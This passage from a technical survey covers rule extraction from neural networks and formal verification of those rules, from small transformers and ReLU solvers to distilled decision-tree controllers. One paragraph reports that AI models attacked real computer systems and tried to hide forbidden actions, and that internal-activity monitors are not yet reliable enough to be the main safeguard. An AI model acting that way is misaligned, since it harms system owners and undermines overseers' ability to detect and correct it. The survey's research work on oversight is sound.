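Extraction can be exact when a small transformer has learnt a single task. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of 101 cells changes from one step to the next. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours. The complete rule is a table with eight entries, one for each combination of values in the left (L), centre (C) and right (R) cells.

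Gray left one entry out of the training signal, so the transformer never received the correct output for that combination. It could learn the entry only indirectly, from the errors a wrong value caused in later steps, where it did receive correct outputs. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 transformers had recovered the missing entry. When Gray trained for 220 passes on the entries that had failed at first, 47 of 60 succeeded.

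For two transformers that had recovered the entry perfectly, Gray described the output with a polynomial in L, C and R. The exact polynomial for this rule is:

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

The polynomials fitted the transformers' outputs without error, but this alone is not evidence of XOR, because a polynomial with eight coefficients can reproduce any table with eight entries. The coefficients are more informative because the exact formula for XOR has a coefficient of LCR that is −2 times that of each pair. In the fitted polynomials, these coefficients ranged from −25.3 to 46.1, a ratio of about −1.8.

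Gray acknowledges that the polynomial describes what the transformer computes but not how. Further tests give a rough idea of the mechanism. Information about the neighbouring cells starts to appear after the first layer, but a linear probe can read the XOR only after the second. Switching off the second layer reduced accuracy by 100%, and switching off the first reduced it by 79% to 87%.

An assessor could obtain the same table by running the transformer on the eight combinations. This would also identify the transformers that had not recovered the missing entry. But the table completely describes the transformer only if the other 98 cells never affect the result. Gray's 2,000 test rows support this for the rows that the transformer is likely to receive, but there are 2^101 possible rows.

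A formula can describe a network's computation better than a list of rules. Gray builds on a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a transformer trained to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The transformer represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. Their sum is 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Researchers have also used an understanding of how a small transformer performs another simple task to prove a bound on its accuracy.

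In all these cases, the researchers knew the task and could guess what kind of description to look for. A general language model has learnt very many tasks, and nobody has a list of them.

### Larger models in 2026

Recent work on larger models has focused on what individual units respond to. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI company, published an essay arguing that most units in large language models have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning.

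The estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model with 32 billion parameters, is about 90%, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the result important but points out that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable.

Even if 70% of the units in GPT-2 XL had a single main meaning, about 92,000 would not. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, raises a more basic objection in the Hindustan Times article. A unit that responds to pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with a unit for socks. Labels for individual units don't reveal such combinations, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of units. An assessor would still need rules for how the units work together.

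Goodfire's later work suggests that relatively few units matter at a time. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in a model, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This could make descriptions much shorter. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare situations. A harmful behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers could depend on the weak activations without noticeably affecting the average.

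Two leading research groups have turned away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

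Part of the reason is that the models have changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its output may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. For such work, the team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. A monitor can detect a problem in a particular conversation, but it does not give an assessor a rule that covers future ones.

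## Proving that an extracted rule holds for the network

An assessor can rely on a rule for future inputs only if the network obeys it on every input that meets its condition. Let A be the set of inputs that meet the condition and B the set of outputs that the rule allows. The rule holds for a network N if:

N(x) is in B for every x in A

Infinitely many pairs of readings satisfy the condition of the rule "if temperature > 80 and pressure ≤ 3, then alarm", so testing can't cover them all. Random tests can show that exceptions are rare, but the network might still fail to raise the alarm whenever the pressure is between 2.9 and 2.9001. High fidelity can't rule this out either, because fidelity is also estimated from a sample.

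Formal verification checks a rule of the form "if the input is in A, the output is in B" by searching for an input in A whose output lies outside B. If a solver proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in A, and the proof stays valid even if operating conditions change how often each input occurs. The proof shows that the network follows the rule, but the rule itself may still be wrong.

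Most extracted rules could not be proved to hold for the network, because a single exception refutes a rule. ECLAIRE and REM-D combine their rules by voting, so the network's output can contradict an individual rule even when the rule set as a whole predicts that output correctly. Methods that prove rules therefore usually adjust a rule's condition until a proof succeeds.

### Validity interval analysis

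*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) describes validity interval analysis, a method for proving if-then rules. The method assigns each unit an interval that must contain its activation, then narrows the intervals in two phases. The forward phase calculates the lowest and highest activation each unit can have, given the intervals in the layer below. The backward phase uses the intervals in one layer to exclude activations in the layer below. Both phases use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

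To prove a rule, the method restricts the inputs to A and the output to values that the rule forbids. If the intervals then contradict each other, no input in A can produce a forbidden output, so the rule holds.

Take a network that compares two redundant sensors, with readings x1 and x2 between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

The network reports a fault if y > 0.5. Thrun used the logistic function, but the method works with any activation function that never decreases, and ReLU makes the arithmetic easier.

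The forward phase is enough to prove the rule "if x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≤ 0.2, then fault":

1. The difference x1 − x2 is between 0.6 and 1, so h1 is between 0.6 and 1.
2. The difference x2 − x1 is between −1 and −0.6, so h2 is 0.
3. Their sum y is between 0.6 and 1, which is always above 0.5.

The rule "if both readings are between 0.4 and 0.8, then no fault" is also true, because the readings differ by at most 0.4. But here the forward intervals are too loose:

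1. Both differences are between −0.4 and 0.4, so h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 0.4.
2. Their sum y is between 0 and 0.8, which includes values above 0.5.

The sum h1 + h2 can reach its upper limit of 0.8 only if both terms are 0.4, which would require each sensor to read higher than the other. The backward phase detects this contradiction. A fault requires h1 + h2 > 0.5, and h2 is at most 0.4, so h1 must exceed 0.1. By the same argument, h2 must exceed 0.1. Then x1 is greater than x2 and x2 is greater than x1, which is impossible, so the rule holds.

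With three hidden units, both phases together can fail to prove a true rule. Suppose the units compute x1, x2 and 1 − x1 − x2 for inputs between 0 and 0.5, and the output is their sum. The output is always 1, so the rule "the output is below 1.2" is true. The intervals for the three units are 0 to 0.5, 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1, which allow a sum of up to 2. Assuming an output of at least 1.2 only raises the lower limit of the third unit to 0.2, and then no interval shrinks further. The method can miss correct rules because it analyses each layer separately, as Thrun acknowledges, so a failed proof is not evidence that the rule is false.

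Thrun applied the method to a network with five hidden units that had learnt to predict the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. A configuration is safe if the arm does not hit the table. Starting from a random configuration, the method widened the range of each angle as long as it could still prove the rule. One rule classified a configuration as safe whenever one angle was at most 90.5° and another was at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations.

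Later rules each added much less coverage. The first ten covered 30.2% of configurations on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe configurations is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space. The rules are also proved only for the network, so if it predicts the position wrongly, the arm may hit the table in a configuration that a proved rule classifies as safe.

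### Splitting on each ReLU

Modern solvers can settle the cases that intervals leave open. A ReLU unit is off if its weighted sum is zero or less, and its activation is then 0. Otherwise it is on and passes the sum on unchanged. Once a solver has fixed the state of every unit, the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, and linear programming can check the rule exactly. For readings between 0.4 and 0.8, the sensor network has four cases:

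| h1 | h2 | Condition | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | 0.4 |
| off | on | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 | 0.4 |
| off | off | x1 = x2 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | impossible | | |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the network never reports a fault. But each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so n units have 2^n combinations of states. The networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions, have 300 ReLU units each, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

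Solvers try to avoid most of these cases. Many units have the same state for every input in A, like h2 in the rule for x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≤ 0.2, so they need no split. Better bounds help too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the method CROWN, which bounds each unit by a weighted sum of the network's inputs instead of by two fixed numbers. If a unit's weighted sum s is between a negative number l and a positive number u, its activation is at most:

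u(s − l)/(u − l)

In the sensor network, l is −0.4 and u is 0.4, so h1 is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.2 and h2 is at most 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.2. When we add these two bounds, the inputs cancel and we get y ≤ 0.4, which proves the rule without any split. The same cancellation proves the rule in the example with three units.

If the bounds are still too loose, the solver picks an undecided unit and calculates new bounds for two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It continues splitting until it has proved the rule in every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so 40 units that all need splitting produce about a trillion cases.

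### The complexity of checking rules

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Adrian Wurm, September 2025) examines whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. Checking whether a ReLU network obeys a rule is co-NP-complete for threshold, oblique and M-of-N rules. Wurm interprets fuzzy rules as monotonicity rules, such as "raising the temperature never switches the alarm off", and checking these is also co-NP-complete.

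Every "no" answer to a problem in co-NP has short evidence. If a rule is false, linear programming can quickly find a counterexample from a list of which units are on and off. There may be no comparably short proof that a rule is true. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no algorithm solves them in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is an open question.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses with three conditions each, into a network:

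1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
2. Two units represent the variable and its negation. They compute f(2x − 1) and f(1 − 2x), where f replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. At most one of the two is positive.
3. Each clause becomes a unit that applies f to the sum of its three conditions. It is 0 if all three are 0.
4. For q clauses, the output is max(0, sum of the clause units − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is 1.

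The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" holds exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. For the formula "(P or Q or R) and (not P or not Q or not R)", setting P to 1 and Q and R to 0 makes both clause units 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which breaks the rule. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

Wurm also considers whole rule sets. A set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for threshold, oblique and M-of-N rules, so it is at least as hard as checking whether a rule holds. A set made up only of monotonicity rules is always consistent and never exhaustive, because a network with a constant output obeys every such rule, whatever the constant is.

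Wurm also proves that if a finite set of threshold, oblique and M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive, the network it describes must have a constant output. The set is exhaustive only if the rules that apply to each input together fix one exact output. Finitely many rules can fix only finitely many outputs, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump from one to another. The theorem applies to numerical outputs, such as y in the sensor network, but rules can still determine the class, "fault" or "no fault", for every input.

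Thrun worked on verifying extracted rules 30 years before Wurm, and also proposed using validity interval analysis to check rules from a decision tree learner. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, also extracted rules and proved them with a solver. The abstract of Wurm's paper states that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, which is wrong. Part of Wurm's complexity result was also already known. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out, the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex had used 3-SAT to show that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Wurm's paper extends this to more kinds of rule and to whole rule sets.

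### Activation patterns as candidate rules

Gopinath and colleagues base their rules on activation patterns, which specify whether certain units are on or off. If a pattern fixes every unit up to a certain layer, the inputs that match it satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In their example, the first layer computes max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x1 + x2). The pattern with the first unit on and the second off gives the oblique rule that if x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the network always predicts class 1.

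They find such patterns in two ways. In the first, they start from a single input, record every unit's state, and drop states as long as a solver can prove that the prediction stays the same. In the second, they fit a decision tree to the states in one layer, keep the branches in which all recorded inputs lead to the same prediction, and check these with the solver. Patterns in a single deep layer usually cover more inputs, but a reader can't interpret them directly.

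The researchers tested one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which has six layers of 50 ReLU units. It reads five values, such as the distance to another aircraft and its heading, and recommends one of four turns or "clear of conflict". About 109,000 of the 384,221 recorded inputs shared a pattern in the fifth layer, and the output for all of these 109,000 was "clear of conflict". After the researchers made the pattern stricter twice, Reluplex proved a rule based on it within five minutes.

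The paper also derives 3,600 rules about the inputs from the same pattern. Reluplex proved all of them in about a minute each. Other patterns that covered many inputs remained unproved after 12 hours, and the paper gives no overall success rate.

The proved rules are narrow. The 3,600 rules correspond to only 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule. Gopinath and colleagues also converted the rules into boxes, which are easier to read, and listed 20 of them. In each, the other aircraft's heading is fixed or varies by at most 0.01 radians, out of a full circle of 6.28. An assessor would need an enormous number of such boxes to cover all encounters between aircraft.

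The patterns were more useful as intermediate steps in proving rules that engineers had written. To prove that every input in A leads to an output in B, a solver can first prove that every input in A produces a certain pattern in layer 5, then that the pattern leads to B. Each proof involves only part of the network. For one ACAS Xu rule, the two-step proof took 7 minutes instead of 31. Another rule had no direct proof after 12 hours, but the researchers proved it in a little over three hours by dividing the work into parallel jobs.

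The experiment on handwritten digits used a small network with ten layers of ten units. Ten of the 22 listed input patterns each cover a dozen or fewer of the 60,000 training images.

### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates this process. The tool also allows thresholds on activations, such as "unit 5 > 2,202.6", and uses a newer solver, Marabou. Before each proof, it finds the smallest and largest value of each input and activation among the recorded examples that match the rule. The solver then considers only inputs within these limits.

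One test used a convolutional network for handwritten digits. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 81% of the training images that the network correctly classified as 5. However, the rule is about the last layer, which has one unit for each digit. It requires unit 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other unit except unit 9 to be at most 1,778.3, which is little more than requiring 5 to have the highest score.

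A rule for the digit 2 refers to the previous layer, which has 32 units. Marabou proved that images matching this rule are never classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but timed out for 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

If a proof fails, Prophecy retries it on a smaller region. The last attempt fixes every input to its value in a single example, so the proof always succeeds but shows nothing beyond that example. An assessor who receives a proved rule therefore needs to know which region the proof covers.

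The researchers also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to predict when it classifies pictures of cars and trucks correctly. They tested the extracted rules on images but did not try to prove them. The main rule for correct classifications was right for every training image it covered but only 67% of the test images it covered. The reported figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%, so the images covered by the rule were no more likely to be classified correctly than the test images as a whole. A rule without exceptions in the training data can therefore be useless on new inputs, especially when the tree learner chooses from 263,168 activations and has only a few hundred images.

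### Shorter proofs from better explanations

An assessor may also want a guarantee about accuracy over all inputs instead of a rule for one region. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues derived such guarantees from an explanation of how a network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

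There are only 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. But each number added to the input would multiply the count of possible inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues therefore examined the weights and found a simple mechanism. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets from the head by about 3.4, and the head then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention. Between 39 and 40, 40 gets about 77% of the attention, and between 30 and 40, it gets almost all of it.

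They used more or less of this explanation in different proofs:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the structure of the attention head | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on an attention head computing a weighted average, so if the transformer is correct on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on inputs with four. For the input 20, 30, 40, 10, these simpler inputs contain 40, end in 10 and include at most one of 20 and 30. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million.

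The third proof also replaces the exact attention scores with the simple pattern that larger numbers get more attention. That leaves even fewer cases to check, but the proof has to use the values that would reduce accuracy most for everything the pattern omits, so it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. The transformers' actual accuracy is much higher.

A good explanation can shorten a proof by showing which cases can be treated together. It can also raise the guaranteed accuracy by making the proof rely less on worst-case assumptions. Comparing proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for transformers whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely.

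The strength of a proof's guarantee also depends on how the proof combines the parts of the network. Suppose two parts contribute y and −y to a score, where y is 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the third proof would have guaranteed 34.9% instead of 70.2%, for about the same amount of computation.

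The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Validity intervals have the same problem. It probably gets worse in networks deeper than the transformers in this study, which had one layer and no feedforward units.

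*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whichever method produced it. An assessor comparing two explanations of the same network could prefer the one that gives the higher guarantee for the same proof length. But a proof of accuracy needs a formal definition of the correct output. That definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for whether a photograph shows a bathroom.

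### The size of networks in current verification

Researchers compare solvers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks that year's entrants tried to verify. They include:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
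| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small images, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

Verification is less advanced than the size of the largest network suggests. Most image tasks involve checking only whether the class stays the same when the pixels of one image change slightly, and in some of the VGG16 tasks only a single pixel changes. An extracted rule usually covers a much larger region of the input space. The closest match in the table is the network for aircraft parts, whose tasks include if-then and monotonicity rules.

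The vision transformers are also much simpler than those in use. They have two or three layers, and GPT-2 small is more than 1,600 times larger than they are. The team that proposed them simplified the design to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. The competition includes a language task, but the network to be verified has only 4,000 parameters. It classifies sentences that a language model has converted into lists of numbers, and the solver doesn't check the language model.

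Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. The calculation used 27 GB on one graphics processor, or 13.5 GB on each of two. In a network with six layers, their method for dividing the work had to use simple intervals in some places, which shifted the bounds by more than 700. A second method kept the bounds exact but saved less memory. They used it to complete a proof for one of the networks with 100 image classes. Neither method reduces the number of cases created by splitting ReLU units.

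Even a completed proof may not apply exactly to the deployed network, because many solvers reason about exact real numbers while computers round the result of each operation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that an input very close to a rule's limit may satisfy or break the rule depending on the software that runs the network. An assessor can reduce this risk by asking for a proof with a margin, such as y staying below 0.49 when the limit is 0.5.

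Solvers can also contain errors. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One set of tasks in 2025 consisted entirely of false rules with well-hidden counterexamples, so any solver that reported a proof had to be faulty. Another set encoded 3-SAT formulas with known answers as ReLU networks. If a safety argument depends on a rule, it makes sense to prove the rule with two independently developed solvers.

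## Replacing the network with its extracted rules

A developer who can't prove a rule about a network can deploy the extracted rules instead. The network is then used only to produce the rules, and any proof about the rules applies to the deployed software. In this case, the loss in task performance matters more than the rules' fidelity to the network.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* extracts decision trees with 97.9% fidelity from networks that steer groups of drones. A model checker put the trees' collision probability at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But the drones are meant to fly with the original networks, and only simulations connect the result for the trees to those networks. That connection would be unnecessary if the drones flew with the trees instead.

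### How VIPER extracts a controller

Most research on replacing networks concerns controllers, which are networks that choose a sequence of actions and receive a reward for doing the task well. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from such a network.

Fitting a tree to recordings of the network's states and actions fails because the tree's own mistakes lead to states that the recordings don't contain. In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Suppose a good network always keeps the pole within 2° of upright. If the tree makes one poor choice and the pole leans by 5°, none of its training examples show how to recover, so it is likely to make another poor choice. The tree could have 99% fidelity on the network's states and still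 let the pole fall. PAC-distillation doesn't prevent this, because the tree's own runs change the distribution of states.

VIPER therefore also collects states from the tree's own runs:

1. Run the network on the task and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would choose there.
3. Weight each state by the cost of a wrong action, and draw a training set in proportion to the weights.
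4. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
5. Run the tree on the task, add the states it reaches to the collection, and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network controls the system from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network then takes over. Suppose V is 200 in two states. The worst push reduces the total to 199 when the pole is nearly upright, giving a weight of 1, and to 10 when the pole is about to fall, giving a weight of 190.

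An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why plain fidelity is a poor target. A network starts in the middle of a row of positions, moves left, turns off just before the end and earns, say, 30 points. A tree that always goes left matches the network in every state but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A tree that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, yet earns 29.5 points from a different reward at the other end.

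The practical benefit of the weights is uncertain. Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes with weights and 7,967 without them for a perfect score on the video game Pong. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage on Pong or simpler control tasks. They suggest that their oblique conditions, or their limit on leaves instead of depth, may explain the difference.

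### Proofs for Pong and cart-pole

Trees are much easier to verify than networks because the action is constant within each leaf. If the physics is linear, the next state is then a linear function of the current one, and a standard solver can check what follows. Bastani and colleagues proved four kinds of property:

| Task | Tree size | Property | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | small changes to a given state don't change the action | under 2.9 s per state |
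| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | the paddle never misses the ball | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | the pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes | the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 s |

All four trees earned the maximum reward in tests. When the solver Reluplex was used to check a network at the same five Atari Pong states, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

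The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length because a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always heads back up within 40 steps, and the same argument then applies again. The first attempt at this proof failed because the solver found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss a ball that starts near the edge. The tree had played 50 test games perfectly despite this flaw. The original network did not make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it.

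Bastani and colleagues found that the proof succeeded if they either added a single test at the top of the tree or lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units. A developer can make a precise correction to a tree, such as adding that test, whereas retraining a network may change its behaviour elsewhere.

The cart-pole proofs are weaker. The balancing proof covers only ten steps, a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task, and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation. The property of returning the pole to upright did not hold for the first balancing tree or the network it came from, so the researchers had to prove it for another tree, extracted from a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion.

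These trees also take positions and speeds directly as inputs. In a real machine, sensors and perhaps another network would have to supply those values, and the proofs don't cover errors in them.

### Failures after the tenth step

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked decision trees for the cart-pole task over 200 steps. Their verifier starts with a box containing all permitted starting states. At each step, it splits the box along the tree's thresholds, applies the action the tree selects for each piece, calculates where the pieces move, and checks that none contains a state in which the pole has fallen.

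The researchers trained new trees with VIPER and selected three with nearly perfect rewards. The verifier proved all three safe for ten steps but none for 200. A failed proof can be a false alarm because the calculated boxes are slightly too large, but the researchers found real failures in two of the trees. One tree failed in only 12 of 100 million random starts. An assessor who tested it with 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing a failure.

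König and colleagues then used the verifier's counterexamples as starting points for further training. They did this with trees trained directly on the task, but the method works for extracted trees too. In one task, a car has to roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to leave a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, the method produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every permitted start. Further training without the counterexamples achieved this in 46.

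On cart-pole, the method raised the average number of proved steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verifier usually ran out of memory before it could prove more. All these proofs assume that the equations describing the cart and the car are correct.

### Easy and hard tasks

How much performance a tree loses depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves from networks for ten tasks. These are the average rewards for six of them:

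| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Car in a valley (continuous force) | 94 | 94 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander (separate actions) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Cart-pole needs only two actions, left and right, and the next push can usually correct a poor one, so Ringer and Tokic could cut the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing reward. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated two-legged bodies with six motorised joints each. Ten levels of force per joint give a million combinations, but a tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 of them.

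A tree also changes its output in jumps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this effect in a pole controller that can apply any amount of force. The network holds the pole still, while the tree switches the force back and forth, which keeps the pole swinging around the upright position. This may be acceptable for a pole on a cart, but similar jumps can make a walking body fall.

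The share of reward that a tree retains also depends on the network it was extracted from. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues extracted a HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 4,014 points, 96% of the network's 4,189. The 2026 tree earned only 56% of its network's reward, but it scored higher than the 2018 tree because its network was much better.

Suitable features can make a hard task easier. Kohler and colleagues gave their trees the positions of objects in Atari games. Trees with simple thresholds scored far below the networks, even when the trees were large. Oblique trees with 64 nodes, which could also test the difference between two features, matched or beat the networks in six of eight games. The difference between an object's current and previous positions gives its speed, which Bastani and colleagues had supplied directly as a feature. In the drone study, better features raised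 fidelity from 78.2% to 97.9%. But the oblique trees still failed on Walker2d and on Hopper, a one-legged body.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) extracted a decision tree with 100 leaves from a network that controls a simulated power grid. The network chooses from 219 actions that change how the grid is connected. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, and its action was among the network's top three in 99.9%. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network.

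A random forest of 100 trees matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of states, yet it also completed 59 trials. Fidelity therefore predicted performance poorly. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree could outperform the network partly because the network's training was incomplete and the tree was trained only on states in which a line was close to overload.

The task was also easier than choosing among 219 actions, because two of them made up most of the network's choices. One leaf of the tree assigns the same action to 89.6% of the samples. A controller that always chose this action might do nearly as well, but the researchers compared the tree only with the network, the forest and a controller that does nothing. In one completed trial, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The researchers did not formally verify the tree, and they recommend separate safety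 checks before any real use.

The network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. The tree would therefore be a misleading explanation of the network, but this doesn't matter if the tree replaces the network as the controller.

### Networks made of logic gates

A developer can also replace the network with another network that is easier to verify, such as a differentiable logic network. Each unit in this network applies a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to two true-or-false inputs. Ordinary training needs gradual adjustments, so each unit computes a weighted mixture of gates during training and afterwards keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

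In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) trained logic networks to imitate the output probabilities of ordinary networks on 20 tabular tasks. The largest gain was on a liver-disease task, where the logic network's balanced accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.9%, compared with 79.3% for the network it imitated. The logic network needed about 4,600 gate operations per decision, compared with 8.4 million for the original network.

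Most gains were much smaller. Averaged over all 20 tasks, logic networks reached 76.9% without a teacher and 77.9% with the best of four ways of using one. The teachers themselves reached 85.5%. The logic networks are at least easy to trace. In one example, a patient's blood values produced eight votes for hepatitis C and seven for "healthy", and a reader can follow each vote back to thresholds on those values.

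Logic gate networks suit formal verification because the whole network is a logical formula. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a SAT solver to check networks for fairness over all possible inputs. The solver searched for two people who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity but are classified differently, even though the network is confident about one of them. It finished within eight hours for every network except the credit-task networks with more than 100 gates per layer. All the networks were small, with three layers of at most 300 gates each.

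### Exact conversion through truth tables

Truth-table networks convert exactly into logic because each filter has at most nine true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output. The filter can use ordinary weights internally. A computer tries every input combination, of which there are at most 2⁹ = 512, records the outputs in a table and converts the table into a short formula.

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues) gives an example of a filter with four inputs. Only 0001 of the 16 possible combinations switches the filter on, so its formula is "the fourth input is true and the other three are false". The filter moves along a list of a person's features: male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in the UK. In its first position, it gives the rule "born in the US, not male, no university and not married". In the second, it gives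 "born in the UK, no university, not married and not born in the US". The last condition is redundant because nobody is born in both countries. The final layer adds up the weighted outputs of all the rules.

The rules match the network exactly until the method merges similar ones to shorten the list, which can change some outputs. Exact rules can also be far too numerous for an assessor to read. On a dataset with 23,689 genetic features, the method produced 9,472 rules.

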